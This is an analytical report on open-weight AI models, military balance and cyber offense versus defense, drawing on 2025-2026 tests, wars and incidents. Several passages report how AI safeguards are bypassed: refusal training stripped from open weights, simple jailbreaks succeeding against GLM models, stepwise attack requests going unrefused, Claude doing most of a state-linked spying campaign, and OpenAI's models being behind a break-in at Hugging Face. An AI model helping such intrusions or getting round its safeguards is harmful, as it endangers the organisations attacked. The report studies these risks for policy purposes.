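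It isn't clear yet whether the chip shortage is making Chinese models fall further behind. Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag in general ability rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. These estimates cover different periods and abilities, and each change is small enough that a single strong release could reverse it.

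### What does not spread with the weights

Once other people have a model's weights, its developer can't monitor how they use it, ban them or recall the model, and they can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. The model's safeguards may also be weak to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test with it.

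In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly described a malicious hacking purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models. These results suggest that GLM-5.2 had some effective training to refuse openly harmful requests but little protection against dangerous requests that don't state a malicious purpose.

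Fasano and colleagues reported that simple methods got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but SaferAI reported a similar contrast with closed models.

Closed models have weaknesses too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of widely effective ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. But for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one of two models released six months apart as the other. A closed developer can apply stronger safeguards to everyone who uses its service, which an open developer can't do.

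Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. Unlike monitoring, this protection carries over to every copy of the weights. The published model still refused none of AISI's tasks and matched Mythos 5 against simulated networks, so it kept a good deal of its hacking ability. How much protection the reduction adds will depend on how expensive it is for others to train the lost ability back in.

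## Whether access to models changes the balance between armies

Open models lag closed ones by a few months, which is a short time by military standards. Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992 found that opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the study in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) and concludes that armies usually win more through better methods than through newer equipment.

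A published model is therefore recent enough for an army to use, but how much stronger it makes the army depends on what else the army has.

### Who benefits from a new technology

Political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that who gains from a military innovation depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Organizationally, an innovation is hard to adopt if it changes what an armed force thinks its main task is, or threatens the status of its leading groups, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

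Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favor rich, established armies, while innovations that require reorganization give rising powers a chance, because the leading army may believe it is still ahead until it loses. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used carrier planes mainly as spotters for its battleships. Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to copy carrier warfare and failed.

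In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argues that if armies can use much the same software as businesses, it will spread quickly and no country will keep a lead for long. Armies would then compete through size, training and plans. But if the most important military software has no civilian equivalent, the first army to develop it could stay ahead. Horowitz's example is a program that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed.

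Horowitz was writing about narrow systems that each do one task. General models have since made it more likely that armies can use commercial AI for work such as analyzing intelligence, because the same model can serve both an office and a headquarters. It is still plausible that armies will need AI built specifically for the battlefield, where an enemy jams signals and tries to deceive the software. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that commercial AI depends on plentiful data, which war rarely provides.

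Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, dispute the idea that a rising state can catch up cheaply by copying the leader's research. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but modern weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. China has struggled to match American fighter jets. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per thousand lines. At that rate, a jet with several million lines of code would have tens of thousands of defects, and even a small one could ruin a mission.

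Gilli and Gilli's argument about imitation applies unevenly to AI. An army that downloads a model's weights gets an exact copy, so it doesn't have to imitate the model. It still has to connect the model to its own sensors, radios and weapons, which is the kind of work Gilli and Gilli consider hard. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that they say little about the arms trade. A state that can buy a finished system with AI already built in doesn't need to copy anything.

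Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain power over decades by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies. Inventing them first or dominating the newest industries matters less. Spreading them requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to factories and offices. Greater productivity later pays for a stronger army.

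Ding's theory implies that the country whose businesses use AI most widely will gain most, regardless of who has the best model at a given time. The signatories of the July industry letter hold a similar view of American leadership. But rival economies can use open models too, so the theory supports the United States publishing its models only if American companies make better use of them than Chinese companies do.

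The three theories make different predictions because they concern different things. Horowitz's theory is the most useful for predicting the next few years, when armies will have similar models but very different abilities to reorganize. Gilli and Gilli's theory explains why a poor state with a good model still won't have a good air force. If Ding is right, the largest effect on the balance of power may come through civilian industry, long after any particular model is obsolete.

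### Quantity against quality

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026) examines the military effects of AI on four competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense. It concludes that the United States should use AI to field larger forces, deceive its enemies, give local commanders freedom, and make its networks more resilient.

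Their argument about quantity uses a model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it as follows. Red has R units and Green has G. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The losses are then:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant. If it is positive, Green will run out of units first, and if it is negative, Red will. Each side's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers. In MacKay's example, Red has twice as many units but Green's are three times as effective, and Red wins because 2² is more than 3.

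A force's strength grows with the square of its size because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates RAND's argument with 300 advanced autonomous jets, each nine times as effective as one of the enemy's cheaper drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and wins.

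The margin in the table is narrow. According to ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 jet costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. The last row applies that price ratio to the example and gives both sides the same budget.

| Drones facing 300 jets | Strength of the drones | Outcome under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | 722,500 | The jets win, with 99 left |
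| 900 | 810,000 | The two sides destroy each other |
| 950 | 902,500 | The drones win, with 304 left |
| 1,410 (equal spending) | 1,988,100 | The drones win, with about 1,085 left |

If both sides spent the same amount, the jets would have to be more than 22 times as effective (4.7²) to win. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND team treated a ninefold advantage as roughly the most a side could expect against a sophisticated enemy. This was the estimated advantage of Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. Slightly more than three times as many Mustangs as Me 262s could have overcome it.

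These results assume that every aircraft can aim at any surviving enemy. Lanchester also proposed linear laws, in which strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies one of them to ancient hand-to-hand fighting and another to indirect fire, such as artillery shelling an area. Under a linear law, the 300 jets have a strength of 2,700 and would badly beat the 950 drones. They would also beat the 1,410 drones that the same budget would buy. The battle would move toward this linear result if the jets could shoot from beyond the drones' range, or if the sky were so crowded that few drones could attack at once.

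The equations also produce the same winner every time for the same starting forces, while real wars can go either way. They help explain why a large, cheap force might beat a small, expensive one, but they can't show that a particular force would.

### Hiding, finding and command

Better AI may not favor the side with the best satellites, even though software can search through more images than human analysts can. ScienceBlog's account of the RAND study gives two reasons. The side that is hiding can use AI too, to time its movements around satellite passes, send false radio traffic and direct large numbers of decoys. And combining many uncertain reports into one correct picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method guarantees a fast answer as the problem grows, and extra computing power doesn't supply information that the sensors never collected.

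A weaker army could benefit from this, because decoys are usually cheaper than the weapons they imitate. It would need to practice deception routinely, though, and RAND's researchers note that past successes often relied on talented amateurs.

RAND's researchers don't expect AI to put one all-knowing commander in charge. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, so senior officers will still do best to set objectives and let local units decide how to achieve them. An army whose leaders don't trust junior officers may find delegating like this harder than adopting any software. In cyber operations, the researchers think AI could eventually help defenders by letting programmers write code with fewer flaws.

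### What the poorer side still has to buy

In the example of the 950 drones, AI mainly removes the need for pilots. An air force doesn't have to train 950 of them, build cockpits with life support, or fly the aircraft constantly to keep people in practice, and it can store the drones for years, as it would missiles.

The aircraft are still expensive. According to ScienceBlog, an American F-35 costs about $80 million. If each of the 300 jets cost that much and each drone cost 4.7 times less, the jets would cost $24 billion in total and the drones about $16 billion. A country that couldn't afford the jets probably couldn't afford the drones. The saving would matter most to fairly rich countries, especially those with small populations and high wages, which Horowitz also expected to want military AI.

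The poorer side would need engines, radar, weapons, fuel, airfields, communications that survive jamming, and factories that can replace losses. Layton (2026), in *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model*, argues that modern air forces could not replace their lost crewed aircraft before a great-power war ended. Drones are quicker to build, but only a country with the right factories and parts would benefit.

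A downloaded language model contributes little to guiding a drone to its target. The largest models are far too big to run on a small drone, and the guidance program is usually much smaller and more specialized, so an army could have built it without access to a frontier model. Language models could still bring real gains by helping engineers write software for drones or helping a headquarters plan.

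### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best evidence that a poorer army can now do far more than its budget suggests. Scharre reports that Ukraine produces about four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. A $300,000 explosive drone boat can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ukraine used these boats, along with missiles, to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years of war.

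RAND concluded from the war that artillery had delivered most of the massed fire and that cheap drones could sustainably complement it. Scharre wrote in June 2026 that drones had replaced artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties. Both accounts support the idea that large numbers of cheap weapons have become more important.

AI had only a small part in this. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Scharre observed that people remotely piloted most of the drones on both sides, so each army tried to jam the other's radio links. Jamming has given both sides a reason to add some autonomy. Many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last few hundred meters to a target without a pilot, and some long-range drones navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. These functions make a drone harder to stop, but they are narrow image-matching tasks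 that don't use a model like Claude or Kimi.

The commercial market for hobby drones helped to arm Ukraine. Small military drones use technology that companies developed for hobbyists, and the Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby market. Even the more expensive drones that the US military buys from American companies often contain Chinese parts. Limits on AI models would have done little to slow the spread of these drones.

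The American experience also shows that access to the best AI isn't enough. The Pentagon's Replicator program, announced in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to spend more than $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027, or roughly $3,000 each. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes the American problem with military AI as institutional rather than technological, and presents Ukraine's army as one that learned to adopt new tools under the pressure of war. This is what Horowitz's theory would predict.

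### The 2026 war with Iran

Scharre regards the war that began on February 28, 2026, as America's first experience of a new kind of warfare. In 39 days, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven US service members. When Scharre wrote in June, Iran's government was still in power and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

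He attributes this leveling to both drones and AI, but his evidence from the Iranian side concerns only drones and missiles. Missiles, a much older technology, destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar plane and struck five refueling aircraft. Iran's hold on the strait also depends a lot on geography, since Iran borders it.

The clearest effect of cheap weapons was to deplete American stocks of interceptors. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000, or as little as $7,000 by some recent estimates. At the higher price, one Patriot costs the same as about 114 drones. Firing one can still be worthwhile if it saves a $300 million aircraft, but the missiles run out. Scharre estimates that the United States used about half of its Patriots, and between 50% and 80% of the interceptors for THAAD, another missile defense system. Replacing them will take years.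 Military Strategy Magazine concludes that armies need both expensive and cheap systems.

This disadvantage may not last. The Merops, a new American interceptor drone, costs around $15,000, less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed. If the United States can build enough of them, attackers will lose much of their cost advantage, though they will keep some of it if the lower estimate is correct.

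The United States was the side that made heavy use of AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models on a battlefield. The war is therefore better evidence that cheap weapons help the weaker side than that AI helps it. Despite much faster targeting, the United States didn't achieve its political aims.

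Scharre expects every army and armed group to have similar AI tools soon, because companies developed them and commercial technology spreads. This is probably true of the models themselves. But Maven also combines intelligence from many sources, and the United States had the aircraft to strike thousands of targets. Iran could have used a downloaded model to sort reports or plan attacks, but it would have gained less than the United States did from a model of the same quality, because it had fewer sensors to supply information and fewer precise weapons for acting on the results.

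### China's army

China has more of the necessary equipment, so equal access to AI could matter more there. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals linked to the Chinese army. China's leader, Xi Jinping, describes modernization as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization." In these three steps, the army first acquires modern weapons, then connects them and collects their data, and finally uses AI to manage the data and speed up decisions.

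The articles are mostly about the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. They call for AI to combine information from land, sea, air and other forces, help machines work together, and move data faster. They also discuss using it to manage supplies and get them to the front more quickly. The army aims to match or surpass the American military by mid-century.

Chinese military writers also recognize several obstacles:

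- The army has too little suitable data, and its algorithms aren't good enough. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has less combat experience to learn from than Ukraine or Russia.
- Many officers who would make decisions with AI don't understand it well.
- AI creates new weaknesses, including hidden backdoors, cyberattacks, and "information cocoons," in which commanders see only a narrow selection of information.

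Wang and colleagues found little discussion of some dangers prominent in Western work, such as uncontrolled AI and escalating crises. They also warn that academic articles may not reflect what the army does in practice. The list of obstacles may not be proof of weakness, since an army that discusses its problems openly may be more likely to fix them.

Reuters reported in 2024 that a group including researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's open model Llama to answer questions about military intelligence. The project, called ChatBIT, shows that publishing a model can save a rival's army some work, but not that the army gained an ability it would otherwise have lacked. China's own developers have since overtaken Meta in open models, so an American ban on publishing weights would now take little away from the Chinese army.

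Chips may be a more effective limit. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, because an army needs computing power to run many copies of a model at once. If two armies have equally good models, the one with more chips can examine more images, test more plans and support more users. China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, but the Chinese army doesn't need most of the country's chips and could take priority over civilian users in a crisis. The national shortage might therefore affect businesses much more than the army.

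American use of AI is growing too. Scharre reports that more than one million of the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff have used the AI models on its networks. That figure doesn't show whether the models improve their work. He wants the Pentagon, which already counts its ships and aircraft, to also track how much computing power it has, how heavily staff use it, and whether it improves speed and accuracy.

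### What could upset deterrence

Drones and targeting software change how armies fight, but nuclear weapons deter the largest powers from fighting each other. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, ask what would have to be true of AI for that to change. Their first major uncertainty is how much AI will speed up military science.

In one scenario, AI makes research into undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so each decade brings a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one was first deployed, the science of undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where it had been expected to be when that submarine retired. Russia and three NATO countries rely on such submarines being hard to find, because a country that could destroy all of a rival's submarines might think it could strike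 first without retaliation.

No one knows if AI can accelerate research that much. Pruet and colleagues describe serious disagreement among scientists and very few measurements of AI's effects on research. AI's mathematical results since the paper appeared in February 2026 make large gains in theoretical work more believable, but a detector still has to work in the ocean, and building and testing one takes time.

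Another uncertainty is whether ten times as much computing power would let a country make discoveries decisively faster. If so, the United States and perhaps China would pull away from other countries, even if they all had the same published model. If modest computing power were enough, smaller states might develop weapons that threaten the large ones. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much useful AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computers to national purposes in an emergency.

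Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden also affects whether a country that is permanently behind would attack the leader. If the leader's advantage grows gradually, the weaker country has little to gain from attacking, since it can live with a small disadvantage. If the leader could suddenly gain decisive superiority, the weaker country might prefer to sabotage the leader's AI program or go to war before that happened.

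Open models could reduce this temptation. A country that expects to have a comparable model within months has less reason to start a war over its rival's current one. It can also test a published model, whereas it has to guess what a secret one can do, and Horowitz warns that countries tend to assume the worst when they guess. But open models would help little if a lead of a few months were enough to win, or if the rival kept its best military systems secret.

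AI might also make secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues distinguish facts about people, such as war plans, from technical facts that a capable enough researcher could rediscover. A model could in theory work out the principle behind a weapon without anyone stealing a document. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy US national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies might find American forces by recognizing patterns in their operations. This could help a weaker state more than most military uses of AI, since it requires good analysis but no fleet. The decoys and false signals that RAND's researchers recommend are one defense against it.

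### Which armies gain from open access

The United States would have strong military AI even without open models, because its companies develop the best closed ones. China would too, because its developers could supply their models to the army privately. The chips Chinese developers get from American companies, and what they gain by distilling those companies' models, could affect the Chinese army's strength much more than American open models do, which supports Amodei's emphasis on chips.

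American allies can often buy access to closed models, so published weights mainly give them independence. Very poor states with weak armies would get better translation, planning and office work, but few could turn this into battlefield power without spending heavily on weapons and training.

Countries with capable engineers and a functioning arms industry but no frontier developer probably gain the most from open access, especially if American companies refuse to serve them. Iran is one example. It would have had the missiles and drones that did the damage in 2026 even without any open model. But a good open model could help it analyze intelligence, find weaknesses in foreign networks and improve the software in its next drones, and Iran would find it difficult to train a comparable model itself.

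The strongest open models are Chinese, so the US government can't keep them from Iran by restricting American publication. A Chinese ban on publishing weights would also fail if the Chinese government privately gave Iran a copy.

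## Whether cyberattackers or defenders gain more

Wider access to AI models could change the balance in hacking much sooner than on the battlefield, because a hacker needs little besides a good model and some computers, while an army also needs aircraft, fuel and factories. But the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw in a program also lets the program's owner find and fix it.

### Attack first, defense later

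Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, showed that the offense-defense balance can change when both sides spend more, even if neither gains on the other. People often describe the balance as a fixed ratio, for instance that an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses. In one of the paper's illustrations, a defender who can afford to wall off only half of a border gets little for the money because attackers go around, so the whole wall is worth far more than twice as much as half of it.

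A zero day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could patch it don't. Attackers and defenders search the same program, and a flaw that both find is no longer a zero day, so attackers keep only the flaws that defenders missed. If a program has N flaws, and attackers find A of them while defenders independently find D, attackers can expect to keep A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each with probability a, and defenders independently find and fix each one first with probability d, which leaves 100 × a × (1 − d) usable flaws on average. If a and d are both 0.1, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders have already fixed one of those, leaving 9. At 0.5, attackers find 50 and defenders have fixed half of them, leaving 25. At 0.9, attackers find 90, but defenders have fixed 81 of them, leaving 9 again.

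Better tools help attackers while both sides are weak, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, better tools help defenders, who eventually fix almost everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. They found the same pattern in ground invasions, where a large enough army can hold an entire front. They doubt that it applies to missile defense, because some interceptors always miss and a defender can't fill the sky with them without their getting in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect more missiles on both sides to mean more hits.

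The software result depends on strong assumptions, including that developers add no new flaws during the search. In reality they keep writing code, so defenders reach the safe end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than developers create them. The model also leaves out attacks that trick people into giving up their passwords, which don't need a software flaw.

The result also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which probably makes it too pessimistic. If both sides used the same AI model and found exactly the same 50 flaws, and defenders fixed them first, attackers would have none left to exploit instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimized tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do, but they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

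Some people doubt that new technology shifts the balance between attack and defense much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues this partly from long-run death rates in war, which show no clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths don't measure the balance. That seems right, since a weapon that made attack much easier might frighten countries into fighting less. Steady death rates are also weak evidence about software, where a new model can, within months, change what both sides can do.

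### What slow patching does to the result

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. If defenders fix in time a share s of the flaws they find, attackers are left with 100 × a × (1 − s × d) usable flaws. The table shows the result when attackers and defenders are equally good at finding flaws.

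| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixed in time (s = 1) | 80% fixed in time | 50% fixed in time | 20% fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 | 73.8 |

If defenders fix 80% of the vulnerabilities they find in time, the pattern still holds, but the turning point moves from 0.5 to about 0.63 and the later gain is much smaller. If they fix half or fewer, there is no turning point, and every improvement that both sides share leaves attackers with more vulnerabilities to use.

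The speed of repair therefore matters more than which side has the better tools for finding flaws. The organizations in CyberScoop's report fully fixed 26% of a list of known exploited flaws in 2025, well below half. That figure isn't an estimate of s, because attackers were already using those flaws and some organizations will have fixed more of them later, but it makes the right-hand side of the table look more realistic than the left.

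### The flaws that AI found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Quartz (2026), the company kept the model off the market and offered it to selected organizations under Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a comparable improvement in British tests that month, so the ability did not depend on one company's methods.

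About 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. In a little over six weeks, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finding flaws used to be the slow part, but now people can't check, report and patch them fast enough.

The number of publicly recorded security flaws has also surged. More than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck, which did the analysis, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

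A steady share still means more exploited flaws, because 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate a year earlier. Attackers may also take months to use a flaw, or use it without anyone noticing, so the number for 2026 could still rise. However, many of the reports that put flaws on record come from defenders, so the surge in recorded flaws is partly a result of their work.

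Defenders vary enormously in how many flaws they fix. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate could be a good deal higher, because some of those reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it, but it would have to be more than ten times higher to pass the halfway mark in the table.

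### Intrusions with the help of AI

Companies that run closed models publish reports on customers they have caught misusing the models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025, it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

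Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic could ban the accounts and warn the victims. Monitoring stopped these intruders from continuing, but only after the first break-ins and thefts.

Hackers have used an open model in at least one documented case. Google's threat researchers reported in November 2025 that Russian government-backed hackers had used malicious software against Ukraine that relied on a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The hackers reached the model through an online service, so a company could in principle have cut them off, but nobody could have done so if they had run Qwen on their own computers.

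Closed models dominate these reports partly because their developers can see how customers use them. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no record of how others use it, and an investigator who finds a break-in often can't tell which model the attacker used, if any. The reports therefore can't show whether attackers prefer closed or open models.

These cases also leave some doubt about how much AI helped the attackers. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report found that attackers mostly used its models to do familiar things faster, not to gain new abilities. However, the cases all predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so they are weak evidence about what intruders can do with the models of late 2026.

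OpenAI has admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Who should have the strongest models

The signatories of the July industry letter argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers. The example of the 100 flaws shows how both can be partly right. Suppose each side starts with a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, and a new model raises this to 50% for whoever has it.

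| Who has the new model | Usable flaws if defenders fix all their finds in time | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 9.5 |
| Everyone | 25 | 37.5 |
| Attackers only | 45 | 47.5 |
| Defenders only | 5 | 7.5 |

If attackers will get the model anyway, the signatories are right. Giving it to defenders as well reduces the usable flaws from 45 to 25. But if attackers can't get a comparable model any other way, Amodei's worry is justified, because releasing it to everyone raises the number from 9 to 25. Slow patching strengthens his argument, since when defenders fix only half of what they find, their own access to the model removes only 10 of the 47.5 flaws that attackers could otherwise use.

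The disagreement is mostly about what attackers could get without the release, as in Commey's analysis. By the end of 2026, even an ordinary criminal could download quite a lot.

The table counts flaws but doesn't measure the damage they could cause. One flaw in an email program that millions of companies use can matter more than dozens in obscure software, and an attacker may need only one way in. A fall from 25 usable flaws to 5 would make attacks rarer or more expensive, but it might not reduce the harm by the same proportion.

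### Early access and the people without it

Giving the model only to defenders produces the best result in the table, which is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. Selected organizations use the model through Anthropic's service and never receive the weights, so a careless partner can't pass on a copy. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations, subject to entry conditions. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a larger program that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model, which reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to sell the model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

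The advantage is temporary. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks on its own, less than five months after Glasswing began and about three months after the June expansion. Even if GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, the partners who joined in June had little time to prepare. That same month, cybersecurity officials from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems and written that the timeline was "not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Some of these companies sell security products, which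 gives them a commercial interest in the warning that the officials did not have.

When attackers catch up, defenders keep only the benefit of the repairs they have finished. In the example, usable flaws rise from 5 back to 25 if defenders fixed everything they found, and from 7.5 to 37.5 if they fixed half. Defenders who finished their repairs do far better than this if both sides use similar models that find mostly the same flaws. Those who patched few of the flaws they found gain much less from their head start.

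The two hundred organizations in Glasswing are a tiny fraction of those that need protection, but the number understates the program's reach. When the maker of a popular operating system fixes a flaw, the update protects everyone who installs it. Early access for a few large software makers can therefore help small businesses outside the program.

The model can't help secure software that only one hospital uses, or a water company's badly configured network, because nobody with access to it is looking at them. Volunteers who maintain small open-source programs may receive more vulnerability reports than they have time to handle. Subsidized access through security companies may reach some of these people, but many of them need staff to install patches more than they need access.

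The company that owns the model also decides who counts as a defender. A security firm that is given access gains an advantage over one that isn't, and an honest researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has no way to qualify. Emergencies are also hard to foresee, as Hugging Face found when it had to use an open model to investigate its break-in.

Selective access seems the better policy during the first months after a jump in AI capabilities, provided the developer keeps widening the group with access. It becomes harder to justify once attackers can download a similar model, because it then restricts mainly the people who obey the rules.

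### Withheld findings in cryptography

A company can also keep a model's discoveries to itself, as happened in late 2026 with discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

Anthropic had published its earlier results in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems that people rely on. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at this work. The world was already replacing its older methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and it was better to find weak candidates before adopting them.

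On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government secrets, urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers, using unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses didn't affect the new post-quantum standards, and there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies didn't name the affected methods or publish how they found the weaknesses.

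Reports conflict on what the government asked for. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, the NSA was also considering future rules on security clearances for researchers, a first look for the agency at important findings, and limits on what commercial users could discover. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the NSA denied it was slowing AI.

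Secrecy harms defenders less here than with an ordinary software flaw, because a bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing exactly why the old methods are weak, whereas a maintainer can't repair a program without knowing what is wrong with it. Publishing the details now would mainly help attackers, since most systems still use the old methods.

However, a bank that doesn't know which methods are weak can't tell which of its systems to move first. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns that a rushed migration is more expensive than a planned one and may knock important systems offline. People also kept guessing despite the silence. One respected programmer inferred from the NSA's own guidance that the problem might lie in elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*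 (Johnson, 2026) describes rumors that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. A skilled attacker could have learned almost as much from these clues as the public did, without panicking.

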